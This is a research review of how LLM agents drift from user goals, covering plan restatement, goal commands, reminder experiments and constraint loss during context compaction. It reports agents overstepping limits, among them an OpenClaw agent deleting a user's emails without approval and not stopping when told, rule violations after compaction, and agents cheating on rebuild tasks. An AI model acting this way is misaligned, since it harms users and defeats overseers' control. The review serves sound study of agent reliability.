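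Manus seems to have moved away from constantly rewriting the plan. A December 2025 write-up of a webinar with Ji attributes about 30% of token use in early versions to this rewriting. It recommends a separate planning agent with its own context, which returns a structured plan that enters the main agent's context only when needed. The main agent, which may have drifted, then no longer writes the plan, but a person or an agent still has to decide when the plan is needed.

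### Returning to the parent plan after a subtask

The end of a subtask is a natural moment to bring the plan back, since the agent has to choose what to do next anyway. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, built an agent on this idea. Given the context $C$, the model writes a thought $T$ and an ordered list of subtasks $S$:

$$(T,\ S = \langle s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_{m-1} \rangle) \leftarrow \pi(C)$$

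Here $\pi$ stands for the model in its role as planner. The agent attempts only the first subtask, $s_0$. If $s_0$ is a single action, the agent carries it out. If not, the agent repeats the whole procedure on $s_0$ and produces a shorter plan one level down. Once $s_0$ is over, successfully or not, the harness adds the parent's thought and the remaining subtasks to the end of the context, and the model revises them:

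$$C \leftarrow C \,\|\, \langle T,\ S[1{:}] \rangle, \qquad (T, S) \leftarrow \rho(C)$$

The symbol $\|$ means "followed by", $S[1{:}]$ is the list without its first item, and $\rho$ is the model acting as reviser. The agent writes the plan, but the harness controls when the model rereads it.

In the parser run, the first subtask could be to reproduce the bug, which the agent might split into repairing the test runner and running the failing test. When it has done both, the harness puts back the rest of the original plan, which is to find the cause, correct it and run all the tests. The model therefore reads "find the cause" just after 20 steps on the first subtask.

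ReCAP keeps its first prompt and typically the latest 64 rounds of dialogue, and deletes older rounds. Restoring the plan, which ReCAP does in response to an event, therefore also protects it from deletion. Zhang and colleagues worried that the agent would also forget the rules of its environment, so the harness repeats them in full every ten model calls.

The ReCAP paper compares its method with ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and results. Each agent had one attempt per task. The largest gains came in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen. With GPT-4o, ReCAP completed 70% of the tasks in which every action finishes immediately, against 38% for ReAct. In the harder version, where the agent has to do other things while food cooks, the scores were 53% and 24%. These four figures are each based on ten recipes, run ten times apiece. In ALFWorld, a text-based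 household simulator with shorter tasks, ReCAP scored 91% and ReAct 84%, at about three times the cost. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark whose tasks mostly take fewer than ten actions, both scored 63.5%.

The gains are thus larger on longer tasks, as one would expect if the plan fades or drops out of a long context. ReCAP also outperformed ReAct on real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with 44.8% against 39.6%. But ReCAP ran in a modified SWE-agent and ReAct in the simpler mini-SWE-agent, so the method may not explain the gap.

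It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from re-inserting the plan, because ReCAP also makes the agent plan ahead, split tasks and revise its plan. No variant in the paper removes only the re-insertion. The closest one leaves out the reasoning when the agent returns to the parent task, which cut success on one burger recipe from 80% to 55%. Limiting the agent to two levels of planning cut success on the same recipe to zero, so splitting the task clearly accounts for much of the improvement.

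ReCAP brings back the parent plan only when a subtask ends, but the model revises its list of subtasks after every action. If an agent kept adding repairs to the test-runner list, it would never finish the list, and the plan for the date bug would not come back. A limit on the number of steps per subtask would probably help.

### Goal commands and goal files

Some coding agents now have a command for storing a goal. OpenAI added `/goal` to Codex in April 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about LLMs, describes it as a loop that runs until Codex judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Hermes, another agent, has the same command, and Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* credits Codex for the idea. Claude Code also has a version.

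According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the harness stores the objective with the session and uses its text as both the first prompt and the completion criteria. When the agent ends its turn, the harness starts another with a continuation prompt if the goal is still active and within budget and the user has not typed anything. If the agent makes no tool call in that continuation turn, the harness does not automatically start another, which prevents an empty loop.

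*OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, an analysis of the Codex source code by the developer 60ke, gives the wording of this prompt. Codex inserts it as a hidden user message containing the full objective, the tokens used and remaining, and an instruction not to "redefine success around a smaller or easier task". The message also requires the model to check the actual state of the work against the objective before declaring success. When the user edits the goal, Codex inserts a different prompt to tell the agent that the new objective replaces the old one and to steer it away from work that served only the old one. The parser user who wants `reports` fixed as well could edit the goal at step 30, and later restatements would include both folders.

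After each turn in Claude Code, a small, fast model reads the goal and the conversation and judges whether the agent has met the goal, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. If not, Claude Code gives the agent the model's reason as guidance for its next turn. A reason such as "The tests in `parser` still fail" would be more specific than a copy of the request, but it might not mention the folder limit.

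Both products make these restatements between turns. A turn lasts until the agent sends a message without a tool call, so the parser agent's 50 steps could all belong to one turn. The goal command would then do nothing about the test runner at step 45, because the agent would not have tried to stop. The command is better suited to an agent that gives up early or wrongly claims to have finished.

OpenAI recommends that a goal state the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt and when it should give up. Anthropic similarly asks for one measurable end state, a way to check it and any constraints that matter, in up to 4,000 characters. A goal for the parser job could read: "All tests in `parser` pass, as shown by a full test run, and no file outside `parser` has changed. If no fix inside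 `parser` works, stop and explain why." The last sentence gives the agent an alternative to editing `reports` at step 38, when that edit looks like the only way to make the tests pass.

Adding text to the goal doesn't always help. The security company Trail of Bits used the `/goal` command to look for bugs in open-source software, and its report *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) warns against giving one agent two outcomes. When the company asked for both bugs and high test coverage, the agent did one far better than the other. This is a practitioners' report rather than an experiment. The warning doesn't count against including the folder limit, which is a condition on the work and not a second outcome to maximise.

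Long instructions can go in a file. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests describing a project in `PLAN.md` and setting the goal "Implement PLAN.md", and almost every goal Trail of Bits ran referred to a file that defined valid bugs. But each restatement then repeats only the file's name, so if the agent read the file 40 steps ago, the details stay that far back unless it opens the file again.

### Text the agent has to fetch

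An agent may well not reread saved notes on its own. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tested this with a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which had to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project. Saha stored four useful notes like those an earlier session might have left, such as the location of relevant code and a warning about one file, but no steps of the solution. In the control run, the agent had working tools for reading the notes and written guidance on using them, but it never called the tools in 114 turns.

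In three other runs, the harness delivered the same notes to the agent. One run used a proxy, a program that adds text to requests on their way to the model. The other two used hooks, programs that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before a tool call. In the hook runs, the agent received a short index of three notes at the start and the warning when it first touched the file in question. In all three runs, the agent went on to use the memory tools itself, which the control agent never did.

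The sample is very small, with a single control run, and Saha built the memory tool being tested. All 12 graded runs passed the tests, including three in which the agent had no memory tools, so the agent could pass without the notes. The hook runs took 95 and 102 turns, compared with 114 for the control run, but Saha estimates that a reliable comparison would need 15 to 20 runs per condition.

The notes also contained facts about code, not goals. An agent could find those facts by reading the code instead of the notes. It can't find the user's request that way, so it might be more likely to look the request up. But I would guess that a drifting agent is less likely to do so, since it typically doesn't detect that anything is missing.

 

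Saha's tool can also tie a note to an event, which suits the folder limit. The harness could insert "Don't change anything outside `parser`" just before an edit to a file in another folder, so the parser agent would read it at step 38 rather than earlier. The choice of event matters because the tool shows each note once and then suppresses it until the next compaction. If reading a file in `reports` triggered the note, the agent might see it at step 20 and not again before the edit.

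Reinserting stored text after compaction protects only what that text includes. In a second experiment, an agent using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had to audit 64 files in 16 phases while the harness compacted its context 138 times. The harness reinserted ten stored facts after every compaction, and all ten appeared correctly in the final report. But the stored facts didn't include which files belonged to which phase. The agent skipped two phases, invented others, including a "Phase 52", and looked for a task specification that had never existed.

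## Does restating the goal reduce drift? Tests with the full history still in view

According to premise 2, restating the goal near a decision restores the goal's influence on that decision. The cleanest tests of this keep the full history in context. The model can still read the original instruction, so any benefit must come from the repetition or its position rather than from replacing lost information.

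An ideal test would compare three versions of the same run. In the first, the parser agent gets no message at step 30. In the second, it gets "Fix the date bug in `parser`. Don't change anything outside that folder." In the third, it gets an unrelated message of the same length, such as a note about office opening hours. Most published tests have only the first two versions, so researchers can't tell whether restating the goal helped or whether any interruption would have. If agents drift by imitating their own past actions, an interruption might break the pattern whatever it said.

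### Reminders in simulated conversations

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked whether drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer or levels off, and whether reminders lower the level. They measured drift by comparing a test model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1 after the same conversation. Let $q_t(y)$ be the probability that the test model gives to output $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. The divergence between them is

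$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The score is zero when the test model and GPT-4.1 agree completely, and it grows as the test model favours outputs to which GPT-4.1 assigns low probability. GPT-4.1 also receives the user's original goal and stands in for a model that never drifts. A model can therefore score badly just by wording a faithful answer differently from GPT-4.1.

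In the first of two tasks, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It had to keep to three bullet points, an academic tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user made conflicting requests such as "Add a personal anecdote." Reminders of the original constraints came at turns 3 and 6. The second task used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations about shop orders and flights, with the models being tested playing the customers. Each customer had a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and reminders restated it at turns 4 and 7. A judge model, OpenAI's o1, rated how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and profile, from 1 to 5.

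On τ-bench, reminders lowered the average divergence by 7% for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 6% for Qwen2 7B and 12% for LLaMA 3.1 70B. In one table, the judge's average ratings rose from between 2.7 and 2.9 to between 3.3 and 3.4. A second table shows smaller gains of 0.2 to 0.6 points, from baselines above 4. It may cover only the late turns, but Dongre and colleagues don't explain the difference. LLaMA 3.1 70B has the largest gain in the first table (0.7 points) and the smallest in the second (0.2). Every model improved in both tables, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

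### The equilibrium model

Dongre and colleagues also propose a model of how divergence changes from one turn to the next. They build on earlier attempts to describe language models as dynamical systems, among which they count work by Li, Liu and colleagues on instruction stability in dialogues (2024). Their equation is

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t(D_t)$ is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, $\eta_t$ is noise that never exceeds $\epsilon$ in size, and $\delta_t \ge 0$ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium $D^*$ is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fitted a straight line to the observed changes:

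$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \hat D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative $b$ means that a high divergence tends to fall at the next turn, which they interpret as a restoring force.

For LLaMA 3.1 8B without reminders, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at 20.4. With reminders, the estimate fell to 17.6, which is the paper's main example of a reminder lowering the equilibrium. The estimate for LLaMA 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The estimate for GPT-4.1 fell from 1.8 to 0.6, although its divergence from itself should be close to zero throughout. These numbers match the scale of the rewriting task, not τ-bench, so the reminders probably came at turns 3 and 6.

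Each fit seems to rest on only seven data points. Eight turns contain seven changes, and the reported rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as expected with seven points. A negative slope is also weak evidence of a restoring force. If divergence varied at random around a constant average, a high value would usually precede a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. Three of the six reported slopes are within 0.05 of −1.

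The fitted process also moves away from its supposed equilibrium of 17.6. With the fitted values of $a$ and $b$, the equation becomes $D_{t+1} = 42.9 - 1.44D_t$. If divergence were one unit above 17.6, it would be 1.4 units below at the next turn, 2.1 above at the turn after that, and further away each time. The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 deserves little weight, and the plain averages from τ-bench are better evidence that reminders helped.

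The paper also gives a bound on how far divergence can be from equilibrium, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the reminders:

$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t\,|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1-\lambda}$$

The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the conversation continues. If reminders outweigh the noise, so that $\bar\delta > \epsilon$, the second term is negative. After enough turns, the distance on the left would have to be negative, which is impossible. Dongre and colleagues call the bound interpretive and don't claim that it holds universally. The mistake is in the absolute values, because their derivation only limits how far divergence can rise above $D^*$. Without the absolute values, the long-run bound makes sense and implies that strong reminders push divergence below its old equilibrium. But that follows from the minus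 sign in front of $\delta_t$, which builds in the assumption that reminders help, so the model can't be evidence that they do.

Even the τ-bench averages are weak evidence about the parser agent. The conversations were short, the models were small or dated, and a simulated customer who has to remember which flight to book doesn't accumulate dozens of its own tool calls. The tests compared only runs with and without reminders, so they can't rule out that an unrelated message might have had some of the same effect.

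### A reminder against neutral text of the same length

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* does include a control of equal length, but for a number rather than a goal. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, read one record per message and wrote down how many it had processed so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but when irrelevant text came before every record, it miscounted in all 20 runs.

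A follow-up kept the irrelevant text and added the exact count before each message. Counting errors occurred in none of the 20 runs, compared with 15 of 20 without the added count. The exact count also worked better than neutral text of the same length, so the improvement did not come from the interruption alone.

Another experiment in the paper comes close to directly testing whether a reminder keeps a model from continuing the errors in its history. The experimenter added 10 to one of the counts in the model's own earlier replies. Without a reminder, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With the correct count before every message, it returned to the right number in all 20, usually after one step. The reminder therefore overcame the model's tendency to continue its own history, but because it appeared at every step, the result doesn't show that one reminder would be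 enough.

A reminder of a count is easy to use, because the model only has to copy the number and add one. A goal such as "Fix the date bug" doesn't contain the next action, so it is more like the rules of the task, which another version of the experiment repeated before every record. One rule required the model to flag any code it had already seen. With the rules repeated, the model made an error on this rule within 25 steps in all eight runs. The chance of a first error was 0.14 per step, compared with 0.004 when the rules appeared only at the start. A list of the codes seen so far lowered that chance to 0.002.

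These are secondary results from one small model, but repeating the rules clearly did not help it apply them. The list of codes helped because it gave the model a fact it would otherwise have had to find in its history. For the parser agent, the equivalent might be "You have edited four files, all in `parser`", which the harness can compute from the log.

### Repeating earlier user messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested repetition in conversations where the user reveals a task piece by piece. They split complete instructions into short pieces and gave 15 models one piece per turn. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the complete instruction at the start. When they received all the pieces in one message, they performed 95% as well as with the complete instruction, so rewording the instructions explains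 little of the loss.

The researchers then tried two forms of repetition with two of the models. In "snowball", every user message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds the new one. In "recap", the conversation is unchanged except for an extra message at the end that repeats all the pieces. The scores are out of 100 and averaged over four kinds of task.

| Model | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | Snowball | Recap |
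|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. The last message of a recap conversation gives the model every piece of the instruction at once, as in the second column, yet GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the earlier conversation in view and 90.9 without it. Something in the earlier conversation therefore lowered its score. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too much on their own earlier, incorrect answers, which fits the imitation explanation of drift.

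Snowball recovered less, about 18% of the loss for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Laban and colleagues put the figure at 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o. The last message in a snowball conversation also contains every piece, so recap's advantage must come from something other than having all the pieces in one message. Recap gives the model an extra turn to try again, while snowball fills the context with repeated text, and either difference could explain the gap. Testing a conversation with an extra turn that said only "Please check your answer" would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers don't report such a test.

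They consider recap unrealistic because a system can't know in advance which user message will be the last. This is less of a problem for an agent, because the harness can restate the goal whenever the agent tries to finish, much as Codex's `/goal` command does. The bigger limitation is that the models in this study never had the full task at the start. Many of their early mistakes were guesses about missing requirements, whereas drift is a departure from requirements the agent already had.

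Repetition seems to matter less when a model reasons before it answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), the researchers gave models the whole prompt twice. When they also asked the models to think step by step, repetition won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. The researchers had expected this because a model's reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt. Similarly, Arike and colleagues suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have resisted drift by reminding itself of the system goal.

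Repeating the prompt can lower a model's scores on some tests, even without drift. According to *PARTREP* (2026), repeating the full prompt raised Qwen 2.5-3B's average accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points but lowered its scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

Repetition may also change how a model works without making it more capable. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) examines whether models explicitly follow a required procedure when they answer questions. A second copy of the instruction removed 30.2% of the procedural failures that remained after the first copy, but didn't change the accuracy of the final answers. Most of the improvement in following the procedure came from the first copy. By analogy, a reminder might keep the parser agent inside its folder without helping it find the bug.

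### Reminders in a coding agent

*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders in agents that fix real software issues. After a tool result, the harness uses fixed rules to check for known errors, such as an edit that failed because the text to be replaced appeared twice. If no rule applies, a judge model checks for less obvious risks. The harness then adds advice for the next action to the context, unless the evidence is weak.

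Most of this advice goes beyond restating the goal. After a compiler error, for example, the reminder tells the agent to fix the reported lines, then run a narrow test. The reminders most relevant to the folder limit warn the agent against expanding a patch into files the evidence doesn't point to.

Qwen3.5-4B solved an average of 36.6% of tasks across three benchmarks without reminders and 39.2% with them. In a separate set of 200 tasks, it also made fewer errors of all four types the researchers counted when it received reminders, although the reminders targeted those types. The researchers didn't test irrelevant messages, but the advice in the reminders is so specific to the latest tool result that interruption alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

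The agent often ignored the reminders. The original model followed 45.8% of them, and training on successful coding runs raised this only to 49.3%. After further training on 2,000 examples of following reminders, the rate was 77.1%. These rates overstate the effect of the reminders, because an agent that has just seen an error message may correct the error without a reminder. Still, they suggest that a small model can write code but make poor use of a reminder.

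The benefit of reminders also increased with this training, to 4.9 percentage points. That figure includes a second type of reminder, which lists the tests that an earlier attempt at the same task failed. An agent on its first attempt would not have this information, so 2.6 points is the better estimate for reminders during a normal run.

Luo and colleagues tried to train an agent to act as if it had been reminded, without the reminders. They had a "student" model attempt tasks and trained it to repeat what it did in successful runs. When the student failed, a "teacher", which started as a copy of the same model, was given the student's run with reminders added and assigned new probabilities to each token. The student was then trained to match those probabilities without the reminders.

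After this training, the 4B model solved 47.9% of tasks without reminders, up from 41.6% just before this stage. The 9B model rose from 50.5% to 55.9%. These gains are larger than the 2.6 points from inserting reminders during a run, but they can't all be credited to the reminders, because the student also learned from its own successful runs. None of the reported variants trained on successful runs alone.

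Training of this kind could replace advice that applies to many tasks, such as checking the compiler output after an edit. But it can't teach the model in advance that this user wants no changes outside `parser`. At best, the model learns to give such limits more weight when it reads them.

### Nudges to a strong agent

These tests mostly used small or old models. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, used stronger ones. Their main agent ran on GLM 5.2, which has a million-token context window, and spent 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning competitions. It had a tool for looking up the remaining time. In one variant, the harness also sent it a short message about the time used when 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the 24 hours had passed.

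The agent did worse with these messages. On average, it beat 63.9% of the human entries, down from 69.3%, and the share of runs that earned a medal fell from 59.4% to 48.9%. In a comparison matched by task, the medal rate fell by 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 17.9. With the messages, the medal rate was lower in eight competitions, higher in one, and the same in the other 20.

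Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that unexpected messages may have distracted the agent. If so, the experiment partly makes up for the lack of controls with irrelevant messages, since it shows that an interruption can itself do harm. But the time is relevant to an agent with a deadline, so the messages could also have made it stop exploring too early. In other experiments, the agents paced themselves differently when they had different time budgets.

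Adding a second kind of nudge to 12-hour runs that already had time messages lowered the agent's average percentile by another 7.8 points. The harness prompted the agent to use its hardware more efficiently whenever processor use fell below 50%. In six-hour runs by a more restricted agent, time messages made no clear difference. The researchers tested many changes to the harness and didn't correct their intervals for that, so any one of these results could be due to chance.

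Information about time may still be useful when the agent requests it. Removing both the time-and-hardware tool and the tools for managing background jobs lowered the medal rate by 8.9 points, while removing only the job tools did not lower it. In Saha's experiment, by contrast, the agent never looked at its saved notes until the harness delivered some of them. Perhaps a deadline prompts an agent to check the time, and Saha's agent had no similar prompt to check its notes.

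Neither nudge restated the goal, so these results don't refute premise 2 for strong agents. But they are a reason not to assume that a reminder is harmless when the agent is already doing well.

### Effect sizes, model strength and timing

The results below use different scales and can't be ranked directly, but they give a sense of how much each kind of message changed.

| Test | Added text | Outcome | Without | With |
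|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B | Exact count before every message | Runs with a counting error | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Dongre and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 8B | Customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 | Judge's rating, 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o | All earlier user messages, every turn | Average score out of 100 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | Advice based on the latest tool result | Tasks solved | 36.6% | 39.2% |
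| Brilliantov and colleagues, GLM 5.2 | Elapsed time, four times in 24 hours | Runs with a medal | 59.4% | 48.9% |

The largest effect came from a reminder that the model could almost copy as its answer. The gains were smaller when the model had to work out what the reminder meant for its next step, as an agent with a goal usually does. None of the rows covers a current frontier agent whose original goal was restated during a long run.

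Model strength probably matters in two opposing ways. Weaker models have more to gain from reminders because they are more likely to drift and less likely to restate the goal unprompted. But they are also worse at following reminders, as the 45.8% rate for Qwen3.5-4B suggests. Reminders may therefore help mid-strength models most, if those models still drift but reliably follow a reminder. Comparisons within studies are too inconsistent to confirm this. For example, GPT-4o-mini gained more than GPT-4o from snowball but slightly less from recap.

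The evidence on when to restate a goal comes mainly from studies of the conversation history that a reminder has to counteract. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma and Llama 3 models an instruction such as "Respond in three sentences", followed by a conversation of up to 50 turns. They edited the earlier replies so that either all or none of them followed the instruction. The two versions were nearly the same length, about 4,700 and 4,900 tokens for 50 turns of questions and answers. All four models complied far less often after non-compliant replies than after compliant ones, and the effect of the history grew as conversations got longer.

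This supports restating the goal early, before off-course steps build up in the history. Robinette and colleagues also report that their six mitigation strategies improved compliance by up to 79%, but that is the best result across all six, not an estimate of the effect of repetition.

The effect of a reminder may also be brief. In the τ-bench conversations, divergence usually dropped right after a reminder, but in some cases it rose again a few turns later. This could justify frequent reminders, but *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* found harm from repeating rules at every step. Linking reminders to events avoids some of this conflict. In the coding experiments by Luo and colleagues, advice tied to the latest tool result generally helped more than guidance that stayed in view throughout the run.

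## Keeping the goal when the context is summarised

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to archive old email. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails. Yue twice told it to stop, but wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran to the computer it was running on and killed the processes.

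The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had gone well for weeks on a test inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the deletions began afterwards. If so, the agent may have been working from a summary that left out her instruction.

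The reminder tests described so far mostly kept the original instruction in the context. When a summary omits the instruction, premise 1 holds in its strongest form, because text no longer in the context can't influence the next action. It then matters how often summaries omit instructions and whether putting the text back is enough.

### Rebuilding the incident

Wang and colleagues tested a similar request by giving an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails. The agent had to review them all and suggest deletions, but not act until told to. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000. The software did not block the delete tool. After the compaction, a scripted user wrote "Keep going." or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

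The researchers produced 20 summaries in this way and continued from each one with five different phrases, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the instruction was missing from the summary.

Only 25 of the 100 sessions started from a summary that had kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The difference is large, but it rests on few summaries. Five sessions started from each summary, so only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction.

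### Does the missing rule cause the violations?

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more models and more rules. In each episode, the agent first reads a rule, such as never to send email outside the company, and then does a long stretch of ordinary work. The user then asks for something the rule forbids, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer, and supplies everything the agent needs to do it. A program checks the agent's final tool call and records a violation if, for example, the recipient's address is outside the company.

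The main experiment tested nine rules on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Chen ran every combination three times in each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. When the rule was visible in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

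In another condition, the models never received the rule and took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes. Compared with that baseline, compaction removed almost two thirds of the rule's effect.

Nearly all of the increase in violations after compaction involved company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The parser user's folder limit is like the company-specific rules, because nothing in a model's training would lead it to avoid `reports`.

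Chen also had a judge model check whether the summaries had kept the rule in 405 episodes from five of the models, including some in which an attacker had tried to get the rule removed. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the rule was missing. This alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, since a summary that loses a rule may be worse in other ways. Chen therefore edited a summary for GLM-5.1. The model committed violations in 60% of episodes without the rule and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

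GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, so Chen concludes that length was not the cause. But 5,900 tokens is short for an agent, so length could still matter in contexts like the 100,000-token one in the inbox experiment.

In another of Chen's tests, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, all three agents had violation rates between 7% and 13%. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 93% for DeepSeek, 53% for GLM-5.1, which had seemed immune in the main experiment, and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser rather than the agent. This is mostly right, but the range from 33% to 93% shows that the agent matters too. Chen also found that someone who controls text the agent reads can use it to make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

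*The Missing Boundary* reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which the researchers controlled what each summary contained. Five models worked on four tasks that offered both a forbidden action and a permitted alternative. The models never took the forbidden action when they had the full history or a summary that kept the constraints, but they took it in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them. The researchers imposed the omission and chose four tasks that had already produced many violations, so this figure does not estimate how often compaction causes harm in practice. The rate was 62% across the ten tasks from which they chose the four.

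In one task, the user asks the agent to inspect a failed deployment and plan a rollback to an earlier version, but not to carry it out. If a preliminary check fails, the agent should report this and wait for the release owner. The check fails. The shorter summary gives the objective as recovering the service and mentions that a direct rollback is available, but omits the prohibition, and the agent performs the rollback. When the summary includes the original prohibition after the same objective, the same model asks the release owner for permission.

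The shorter summary dropped the limit and also changed the goal. The user had asked for a plan, but the summary gave the goal as recovering the service, which makes the rollback look like the obvious next step. Some of the 87% may therefore come from inflated goals. Even with the changed goal, the prohibition was enough to stop the agent, but a harness that restored the user's whole request would correct both errors.

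Agents sometimes violated the constraints even when these were still in the context. In an earlier part of the study, which used six other tasks, they took the forbidden action in 9.33% of runs in which it was available and the full constraints were present.

### How often summaries lose instructions

Wang and colleagues tested whether constraints survive when a long context is compacted. They inserted one of 15 constraints, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file", at the start of records about 100,000 tokens long. The records came from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and research agents. They then compacted the records with different methods and used a judge model to check whether the constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints survived.

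That average is a poor guide to any particular agent. It includes two simple methods that kept almost nothing, one of which retains only the last five turns. With the same summarisation prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in the research records but only 6.7% in the chats. The researchers had built each chat record by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could easily treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired.

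Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint helped on the chat records, but most were still lost. Retention rose from 3.3% to 37.6% for one model and from 1.3% to 24.8% for another.

Losses in real use seem to be smaller, but they heavily affect limits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a judge model found that the next summary had lost 19% of them. A judge from another model family put the loss at 24.5%.

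| Kind of instruction | Example | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | "Warn the user if the date is invalid" | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | "Pause for review after each phase" | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | "Don't change anything outside `parser`" | 36.8% |

The examples in the table are illustrative. The percentages for the smaller categories are imprecise because only 269 constraints are spread over seven categories, but the gap between constraints on what to build and constraints on what to leave alone is wide.

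The 81% and Wang's 17% are compatible because the tests differ in several ways. Feature requirements, which summaries rarely lose, made up more than a third of the constraints in the real sessions. The agents in those sessions had also been working under the constraints, so their later messages probably reflected them, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted most of their constraints into finished records. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that had been in coding agents' instructions from the start, and none of the methods they tried kept more than 28.6% of these. So the choice of summariser probably matters a lot too.

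Salle and colleagues attribute the pattern to what an agent can recover from its files. After a compaction, the parser agent can rerun the tests and rediscover the date bug, but it can't recover the folder limit because no file records it.

Benchmark scores can therefore also hide the loss. In the same study, agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. Although the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Yet compacting earlier, and therefore more often, did not measurably lower the task scores of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

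Some of these agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they cheated. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could even cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it in its summary.

Losses accumulate because each summary is based on the one before, so a rule that drops out doesn't return. Chen found that violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds. Compacting earlier doesn't easily solve this. Wang and colleagues found that retention reached about 90% when the context was only 10,000 tokens long, but a harness that compacts this early has to compact far more often. If each round kept 90% of constraints, independently of earlier rounds, only about 35% would remain after ten rounds.

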